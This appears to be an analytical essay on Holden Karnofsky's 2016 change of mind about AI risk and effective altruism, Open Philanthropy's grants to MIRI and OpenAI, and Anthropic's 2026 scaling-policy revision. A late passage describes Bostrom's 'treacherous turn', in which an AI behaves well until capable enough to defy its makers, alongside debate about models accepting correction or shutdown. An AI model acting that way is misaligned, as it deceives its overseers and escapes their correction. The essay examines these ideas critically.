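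He found further support in wider history. Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and DARPA, the American military's research agency, had little competition or accountability and produced great value by making risky long-term investments. Jeremy Bentham, who pioneered utilitarianism, used simple logic to reach conclusions that many people found repugnant. Karnofsky would have expected many of them to look foolish by now, but Bentham had called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. Other Enlightenment thinkers, and scientists such as Svante Arrhenius, who worked on the greenhouse effect, also seemed remarkably prescient.

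One worry is survivorship bias, because people remember the projects and thinkers that succeeded and forget the rest. This doesn't weaken Karnofsky's case against his earlier view that feedback loops were necessary for doing good, since a few real exceptions refute that view no matter how many other attempts failed. But Karnofsky also claimed in the 2016 post that such cases are frequent and major enough to be worth emulating, and he needs to know about the failures to support that claim.

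He had made this point himself in 2012, when he wrote that the lack of "failure stories" severely limited the book's usefulness. He also thought the book gave foundations credit too readily. The work that followed did not supply the missing failure stories, since Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* describes commissioning case studies of projects that looked like successes at first glance.

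Of the book's 100 cases, the 14 that Karnofsky found most impressive included nine of the about 22 from before 1950 but only five of the 78 from later. He suggested that the field had become more crowded as governments spent more. American public spending on health, for example, rose from 0.26% of GDP in 1902 to 7.06% in 2009. If he was right, a foundation today can expect less than the old successes suggest.

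Karnofsky responded to the worry about survivorship by saying that the successes came from very few large, prominent foundations, not from a lucky handful among a huge number of funders. This partly answers the worry, but a large foundation makes many grants, and its famous ones may still be rare exceptions. Peter Hurford (2017), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed comparing the greatest successes of the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000 with their total spending. Hurford offered $1,500 for the work, but reported that August that it was not feasible because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

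Some of the other examples do not quite fit the claim. Laboratories like Bell Labs show that good work can survive without competition, but they had plenty of feedback loops, because engineers there built things, tested them and built them again. Bentham raises a different difficulty. He looks prescient because later generations came to agree with him, but his writing may have helped persuade them.

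Karnofsky had a stronger case that the scientists were not just lucky, because many of them made several important contributions, sometimes in unrelated fields. He had also looked up famous scientists to see whether they had been badly wrong outside their own subjects, and generally found fewer cases than he expected. But he did this only occasionally, and admitted that he had not kept good records of his reading.

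### How well past futurists did

Karnofsky's remaining historical claim, that past futurists had been accurate enough to make long-term forecasting worthwhile, is easier to test. Muehlhauser, now working for Open Philanthropy, began checking it in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), which examines a famous book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 45% of the book's forecasts were accurate, but Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had been 90% to 95% confident in them.

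In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky tried to avoid picking people famous for being right. He chose the three leading science fiction writers of the mid-20th century and had a research group, Arb, score the predictions in their nonfiction. The table leaves out ambiguous results and predictions less than 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Correct, all predictions | Correct, difficult predictions |
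|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Karnofsky thought this record was fine overall, though he conceded there was no clear standard for a good one. In the same year Dan Luu graded futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that all had done poorly. The best scored 10%, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%. Some of the gap comes from the choice of predictions and the grading. An assessment Karnofsky cites found about as many true as false among Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and nearly three false for every true one among those for 2019.

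Luu's explanation of the failures matters more here than the percentages. The worst predictors applied one big idea to every subject and knew little about any of them, while people with deep knowledge of a field did much better. Luu picked the successful predictors from memory, so this comparison may also be biased, but it favours careful investigation over simple arguments. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that past exercises taught us little, partly because so many forecasts were too vague to judge. Karnofsky can fairly say that nobody has shown long-range forecasting to be hopeless, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that it works.

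### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy had already based a policy on this reading of history. In April 2016 it published Karnofsky's case for "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts many failures for a few enormous successes. Open Philanthropy would support projects with more than a 90% chance of failing if their expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by probability, was high enough. By that measure, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

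The more often projects fail, the larger each success must be. To match the safe grant, a success has to prevent 5,000 deaths if one project in ten succeeds, and 500,000 if one in a thousand does. Karnofsky's examples, such as Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill, show that very large successes happen, but not how many failures a funder must pay for along the way.

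Under this policy, Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence or defer to expert opinion. Karnofsky expected its best grants to strike outsiders as overconfident and badly informed, which is also how bad grants look. His safeguards were to study each subject deeply, look for the best counterarguments, admit uncertainty and keep to ordinary ethics even when the cause seemed important. These safeguards are sensible, but they depend heavily on the funder's own judgement.

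Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, lists some of the organisation's successes. It began funding David Baker's work on protein design in 2017, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It also paid for campaigns that won promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. The document also lists disappointments, including genetic technologies against malaria that have not yet saved lives. The successes are good evidence for backing unproven ideas but weaker evidence for working without feedback, because campaigners can adjust their methods according to how many companies sign.

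### The rule for uncomfortable arguments

Karnofsky used to expect simple, logical arguments to fail when investigated if they had surprising implications and made many people uncomfortable, even when they had no clear flaws. By 2016, he thought such arguments deserved serious attention until somebody found a flaw, because they often turned out to be valuable new ideas. Besides Bentham and AI risk, he had in mind the cases for freer immigration and for changing land use rules.

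Many bad arguments, including Pascal's Mugging, fit the same description, so the rule can only be about what to investigate, as Karnofsky said. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical, and wanted a thorough investigation before any serious action. "Astronomical Waste" shows why, because its argument seems flawless until someone asks who else is working on the problem.

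He also kept much of his old preference for feedback loops and selection. He thought that effective altruists, including those who impressed him most, still gave them too little weight, and that people with very little time could reasonably support GiveWell's top charities over anything more speculative. In emails with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in early 2014, he compared such a donor to a dentist who knows nothing about Africa but wants to spend a week helping it, and said he would probably tell the dentist to spend the week doing dentistry.

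Yudkowsky had objected that the charity that saves the most lives per dollar today was very unlikely to also be the best one for the far future. Karnofsky replied that he was not claiming it was, and that people should give where they understand what they are doing until they understand something else better. Yudkowsky found this far more reasonable. The health charities have held up well since, and Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* describes them as a high bar for its other grants to help people alive today.

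### How the three changes supported one another

Karnofsky wrote that the three changes had helped cause one another. Once he thought the community was right about AI, he trusted it more, which made him more willing to believe that its arguments about AI were careful. Relaxing his demand for feedback loops made him more open to both the community and its arguments about AI, and the case for AI risk was an example to him of a strange argument that had held up.

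This is fine as long as each observation counts only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of having good judgement. A cause it champions has an 80% chance of being sound if its judgement is good and 20% if it isn't, which makes 50% overall. Outside researchers then find evidence that is four times as likely if the cause is sound as if it isn't. The chance that the cause is sound rises to 80%, and the chance that the group has good judgement rises to 68%. The chance that another of its causes is sound rises from 50% to 61%, without any new evidence about that cause.

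All of these steps are legitimate. It would be a mistake to return to the first cause, start from the group's improved reputation, and apply the researchers' evidence a second time. That would give 86% without any new evidence.

A reader of the long document could easily make this mistake. It lists AI risk as one of the biggest reasons to think better of the community, among the causes on which Open Philanthropy agreed with the community, and among the community's accomplishments. Karnofsky then gives his better opinion of the community as a reason for taking AI risk more seriously. He was describing how his mind had changed and gave no probabilities, so one can't show that he counted any evidence twice.

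Each of Karnofsky's three changes of mind has some support of its own. Even without AI, the effective altruism community's other causes, the people he met and the organisations that lasted support his view of the community. Historical cases support his view of feedback loops, and researchers' reactions support his view of AI risk. But AI was the community's main candidate for a success, and by 2016 its work on AI had succeeded only in getting more people to take the danger seriously. Karnofsky acknowledged that the case was far from settled.

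All three changes moved Karnofsky towards a style of reasoning he had always liked, though he had once treated that liking as a possible weakness. A greater tolerance for abstract argument could have produced all three changes, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

### Karnofsky's audit of himself

In the long document, under the heading "To what extent was I mistaken?", Karnofsky asks whether he should, and easily could, have changed his mind faster. He also considers whether he held his old views for bad reasons. He might have had motives other than finding the truth, such as stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status people. He might also have failed to understand the basic logic of what he was rejecting, or committed fallacies that would have changed his mind almost at once if he had noticed them.

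He knew of no good way to check, but none of this felt true to him. He had talked at length with people who held the opposing views, and new observations had changed his mind gradually. He added that some people had become better informed than he had with comparable effort, and had rationally disagreed with him.

Muehlhauser's 2014 emails support Karnofsky's logic. Muehlhauser listed the questions a busy outsider would ask about MIRI, such as whether accomplished academics agreed with it and whether it submitted its arguments to peer review. The answers were mostly no, and he accepted that non-experts had little reason to believe MIRI's claims. Karnofsky's motives are harder to defend, because people are poor at noticing their own motives.

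Karnofsky is most open to criticism for acting slowly. By 2011 he suspected that experts had a strong unstated objection, yet GiveWell did not interview its three computer science professors until 2014. A few such conversations would have taken little effort. In his defence, his job was to evaluate charities, and he thought about MIRI mostly in his spare time.

Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part. He shared a house with Beckstead, through whom he had learned more about what others in the community thought. His other housemates sympathised with effective altruism but were not closely involved. He wrote that he met many other members of the community through work but saw little of them socially. His April post gives a somewhat different impression, saying that he and many of his staff had many social ties in the community and that his friends included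 some of the people whose opinions he valued most.

Karnofsky thought it "very possible" that his new views on the three issues were as flawed as his old ones, or more so. He would not necessarily think a reader unreasonable for holding his old worldview.

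## Reception and later record, 2016 to 2026

The 2016 post seems to have drawn much less attention than the 2012 critique it reversed, which was one of the most upvoted posts in Less Wrong's history. In September 2016, a reader who had only just noticed Karnofsky's May post on AI risk linked to it in the site's monthly thread of reading and viewing recommendations. The reader suggested comparing it with the critique, and added the long document in an edit.

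Press coverage focused more on the funding. On 14 September 2016 Inside Philanthropy, a news site about foundations, published *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The article reported a $5.5 million grant for Stuart Russell's new research centre at Berkeley and put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk so far at about $7.5 million. It said that Karnofsky, like a lot of people, was "skeptical at first", and credited Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking with bringing the worry to wider attention. It did not mention Karnofsky's own explanation, that experts he had believed existed turned out not to.

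Open Philanthropy filed Karnofsky's post under "Notable Lessons", and effective altruists later used it as a model. Lizka (2022), in *Examples of someone admitting an error or changing a key conclusion*, included it in a short opening list on the EA Forum, the community's main discussion site. Lizka was looking for important, publicly explained changes of mind on subjects relevant to effective altruism, so the post's inclusion does not imply that Karnofsky's new opinions were better than his old ones.

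### A grant to MIRI, with reservations

On 6 September 2016, the day the post appeared, MIRI (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy had granted it $500,000 for the coming year, its largest grant up to then. In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had made it despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research and had decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years.

Open Philanthropy's staff had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. All five came from MIRI's Agent Foundations programme, which studied mathematically how a highly reliable reasoning machine should behave. Four were about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the work, and Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours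 trying to understand why the programme mattered.

The verdict was that the results were not trivial but mostly unimpressive, and in total were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the possibility that had made the cause urgent for Karnofsky.

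MIRI had predicted that, whether or not its research had made progress, reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the research, but Open Philanthropy saw no better way to check. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Karnofsky had concluded that AI risk had no experts, so his staff had to judge the research without them.

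Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and partly to recognize MIRI's early work on the value alignment problem. It thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

One of their reservations was that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid that colleagues would associate them with MIRI. Embarrassment may therefore explain some of the silence that had puzzled Karnofsky in 2012, which he had taken as a sign of an unstated rebuttal.

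Open Philanthropy had said that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research. In October 2017 it renewed the grant at two and a half times the previous yearly rate, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a further award. By then Open Philanthropy had given a much larger sum elsewhere.

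| Date | Recipient | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 for one year | $500,000 |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | $10 million |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 over two years | about $1.33 million |

### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than two years old. It had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this influence than on what the money would buy.

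Open Philanthropy's reasoning followed from the views Karnofsky had set out the year before. It thought that work on reducing AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably be far more influential than any group working only on reducing risk. Since plans made ten or more years ahead were unreliable, a close relationship with a leading developer seemed more useful than committing to one line of research. Open Philanthropy also expected some disagreement with OpenAI, which had at first emphasised distributing AI widely, because it thought that keeping some breakthroughs secure might prove important.

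The sharpest early criticism was of this grant. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman considered whether the money was really for a good safety programme that OpenAI's internal politics made hard to fund. He said that this would pleasantly surprise him, but that it would make the published explanation "a gross misrepresentation".

The forecast about OpenAI's importance was right, but the value of the board seat is much harder to judge. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, so the grant's $10 million a year covered nearly a third of its costs. Someone who later went through the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky thought that OpenAI would certainly have started anyway, and that without the grant it would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner. If so, the grant delayed those steps somewhat,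 but we can't infer much from that about what Karnofsky achieved on the board.

Open Philanthropy's funding for work on the risks of advanced AI kept growing. The total was more than 240 grants and $370 million in an undated count from before the organisation became Coefficient Giving, about 50 times the total in September 2016.

### Beliefs and ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed at the end of its explanation of the OpenAI grant that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had also written that it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading companies "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", who included Amodei and Christiano.

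A serious objection to the 2016 post is that an outsider can't easily tell how much of Karnofsky's confidence came from evidence and how much came from his social circle. Once he had decided that the field had no experts, he relied on people he knew and trusted. He and they became more convinced that AI mattered, and his organisation then gave money to a company that employed them. In the long document, he had called his social circle a minor influence, but he was poorly placed to measure it.

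The best reply is that the people Karnofsky had ties to did not always favour the belief. In 2011 Amodei had been even more doubtful about MIRI's work than Karnofsky was. The 2016 account also relies largely on public events that anyone can interpret, such as the reception of *Superintelligence*. And the review of MIRI shows that Karnofsky's advisers were willing to strongly criticise an organisation from the community he had come to admire.

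Open Philanthropy also tried to make its beliefs easier to check. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a team that Open Philanthropy began to build around 2019 to investigate whether AI would come soon, develop fast, transform the world and be dangerous. The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful reader who did not trust the staff or their advisers could either accept it or show where it went wrong. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a prize contest for challenges to its views on AI, and the winners were more sceptical of the risks than its own staff.

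These efforts help readers who have time to study the arguments, but they don't help much in deciding how far to trust Karnofsky's judgement on questions the arguments don't settle. Daniela Amodei, now his wife, is president of Anthropic. In *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, he discussed whether to sell or give away the equity and conceded that he "could still not claim impartiality" without it.

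### Tools that became agents

Karnofsky had only partly given up his 2012 argument about tools. In 2021 the essayist Gwern, who had written one of the early rebuttals, thought that the rebuttal still stood. Gwern had predicted that governments' promises to have a human authorise every drone attack would not hold, and now pointed to apparent attacks by fully autonomous drones in Libya and to the vaguer principles that the US Defense Department had adopted instead.

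Gwern also thought that systems like GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text, had shown how hard it is to keep tools and agents distinct. Programmers of complicated software often find that it can do things nobody intended, and he expected agency to appear in the same way unless someone worked hard to prevent it.

The drones are mainly evidence about people. They suggest that armies under pressure will give up a human veto, which is compatible with Karnofsky's claim that a tool is possible and safer. The AI agents of 2026 are better evidence. Companies now sell language models that write and run code, operate other software and often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

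Karnofsky was partly right about the order of events. Language models started out as something like tools, but within a few years developers turned them into agents, using further training and programs that carry out the model's suggestions and return the results to it. Tallinn had described much the same thing in 2011 with his "master" program.

### The classic arguments

Karnofsky's 2016 forecast that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 has held up well. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the chance at about 35%. In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing their next major capability thresholds within two years.

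The arguments that such systems will be dangerous have had a more mixed record, and some of the criticism came from Bostrom's own institute. In 2020 Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still considered AI safety a high priority. One of his objections was that people will have time to notice problems and prepare if narrow systems gradually become more general. He also thought that someone living long before the industrial revolution could hardly have influenced how it turned out, and that people today might have as little influence over AI. A reader replied that this comparison works only if AI develops slowly, because anyone who shaped a system that suddenly became more powerful than the rest of the world would have an enormous influence.

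Garfinkel's doubts resemble Karnofsky's 2012 objection that MIRI's work depended on a sudden jump. Many of the arguments for gradual progress could have appeared a decade earlier, and some had. Garfinkel thought the community's reasoning had gone wrong because its members deferred to one another too much and put too little effort into criticising the classic arguments in the years just after Bostrom's book.

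Wei Dai, whose comparison with cryptography Karnofsky had borrowed in 2012, objected that Less Wrong's readers had noticed many of these problems. Another participant did not remember such a strong consensus, and said that people at key organisations were already talking in 2017 as if other views had replaced Bostrom's. This participant said Karnofsky's change of mind did have major consequences.

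Karnofsky had been impressed that critics of *Superintelligence* had no compelling objections. If Garfinkel is right, anyone who put in the work could have found good ones, which weakens one of Karnofsky's reasons. Karnofsky had also resolved in the long document to give more weight to arguments that relevant people in the community took seriously, a habit Garfinkel thought had gone too far. Garfinkel did not conclude that the money was wasted. He was unsure whether the community had given AI risk too much, because so few people had been working on it in 2017.

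Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, raised a different doubt, based on language models. He argued that many people around 2015 had expected it to be hard to build a general AI that followed human intentions. Models such as GPT-4 were general, though weak, and they did what users asked. They could explain what an off-switch was without trying to stop anyone from using it. He did not think this solved the alignment problem, but he thought it should make people noticeably more optimistic.

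His opponent replied that Bostrom had expected weak systems to behave well. Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a system acts as its makers wish until it is capable enough to do otherwise. Such a system might at first sincerely try to please its owner, then discover that it could do so more reliably by putting electrodes in the owner's brain. GPT-4 was also barely an agent, so its obedience was little evidence of how systems that pursue goals over long periods would behave.

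Barnett made the stronger case on whether to update at all. His opponent agreed that it was good news for models to acquire general knowledge before agency, because researchers could study them and use weaker models to oversee stronger ones. But a theory that predicts good behaviour until it is too late is very hard to test, and the two could not find an obvious bet that would settle the matter. Barnett predicted that models would stay about as willing to accept correction over the next few years, even as they became more agentic. In 2026, Karnofsky thought that catastrophic risk from existing systems was not high, and that nobody knew how large the risk from much more powerful ones would be.

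### The community's turn to AI

Effective altruism moved further towards AI after 2016. A disillusioned member wrote in 2025 that when they joined a decade earlier, the movement focused mainly on global poverty, with animal welfare second and advanced AI "on the margins". They thought AI had since taken over. They also complained that clever ideas from the community's blogs became conventional wisdom without the scrutiny that academic ideas receive.

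Another member answered that the community's leaders had changed more than its charitable work. After a quick look at Open Philanthropy's grants, this member doubted that effective altruists were spending less on global health and animals than in 2015. The critic's complaint about AI also rested on the belief that powerful general AI was not close, a belief that has looked weaker since. The complaint about scrutiny is harder to dismiss, because it resembles what Karnofsky disliked about the community before 2016 and what Garfinkel found in its treatment of AI.

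### At Anthropic

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. According to Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025), he works mainly on designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks.

In an interview with Karnofsky, Wiblin said that safety research used to mean theorising with little feedback, but that this has "now reversed completely", so people with many kinds of skill can find concrete things to do. In 2016 Karnofsky had to relax his demand for feedback loops before he could support work on AI risk. If this description of today's work is right, much of it would come closer to meeting his original standard.

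His most important public revision since then concerns AI companies' safety promises. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that year. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it defined levels of capability and the protections required at each, and that it committed the company to pausing if the protections were not ready. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version (Anthropic, 2026). This version separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic plans to do itself, and relies on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals that the company can revise.

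Karnofsky published a long defence of the change the same day, writing that he had pushed for it for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He had come to think binding commitments were harder to get right than he had supposed. He had imagined a system would cross a recognisable line between safe and dangerous. But in May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good case that one risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

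The next level of the old policy seemed to require protecting Anthropic's models from theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in the time available without stopping development, perhaps for years, while competitors continued. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell below the thresholds, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions. He credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

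Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a question of trust, since Anthropic had dropped a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He noted that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made its commitments, though he had helped design the kind of policy that contained them. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy.

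In his 2026 defence, as in the 2016 post, Karnofsky describes what he used to expect and what he saw instead. He also quotes a passage from METR's 2023 proposal to list what it got wrong. But in 2016 he went through his old views, what had changed them and what followed, and then asked how far he had been at fault. In much of the 2026 post he answers objections, defending a decision his employer had just announced. He also presents more of his thinking as unchanged, writing that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal and that he always thought of the first policy as a draft.

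In 2016 Karnofsky was revising beliefs he had no obligation to keep, whereas Anthropic's policy was a public commitment that employees or lawmakers may have relied on. Karnofsky answered that the policy had always allowed revisions, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself. He asked them to judge the new version on its merits, and said he was sure it had problems and there would probably be a fourth version.
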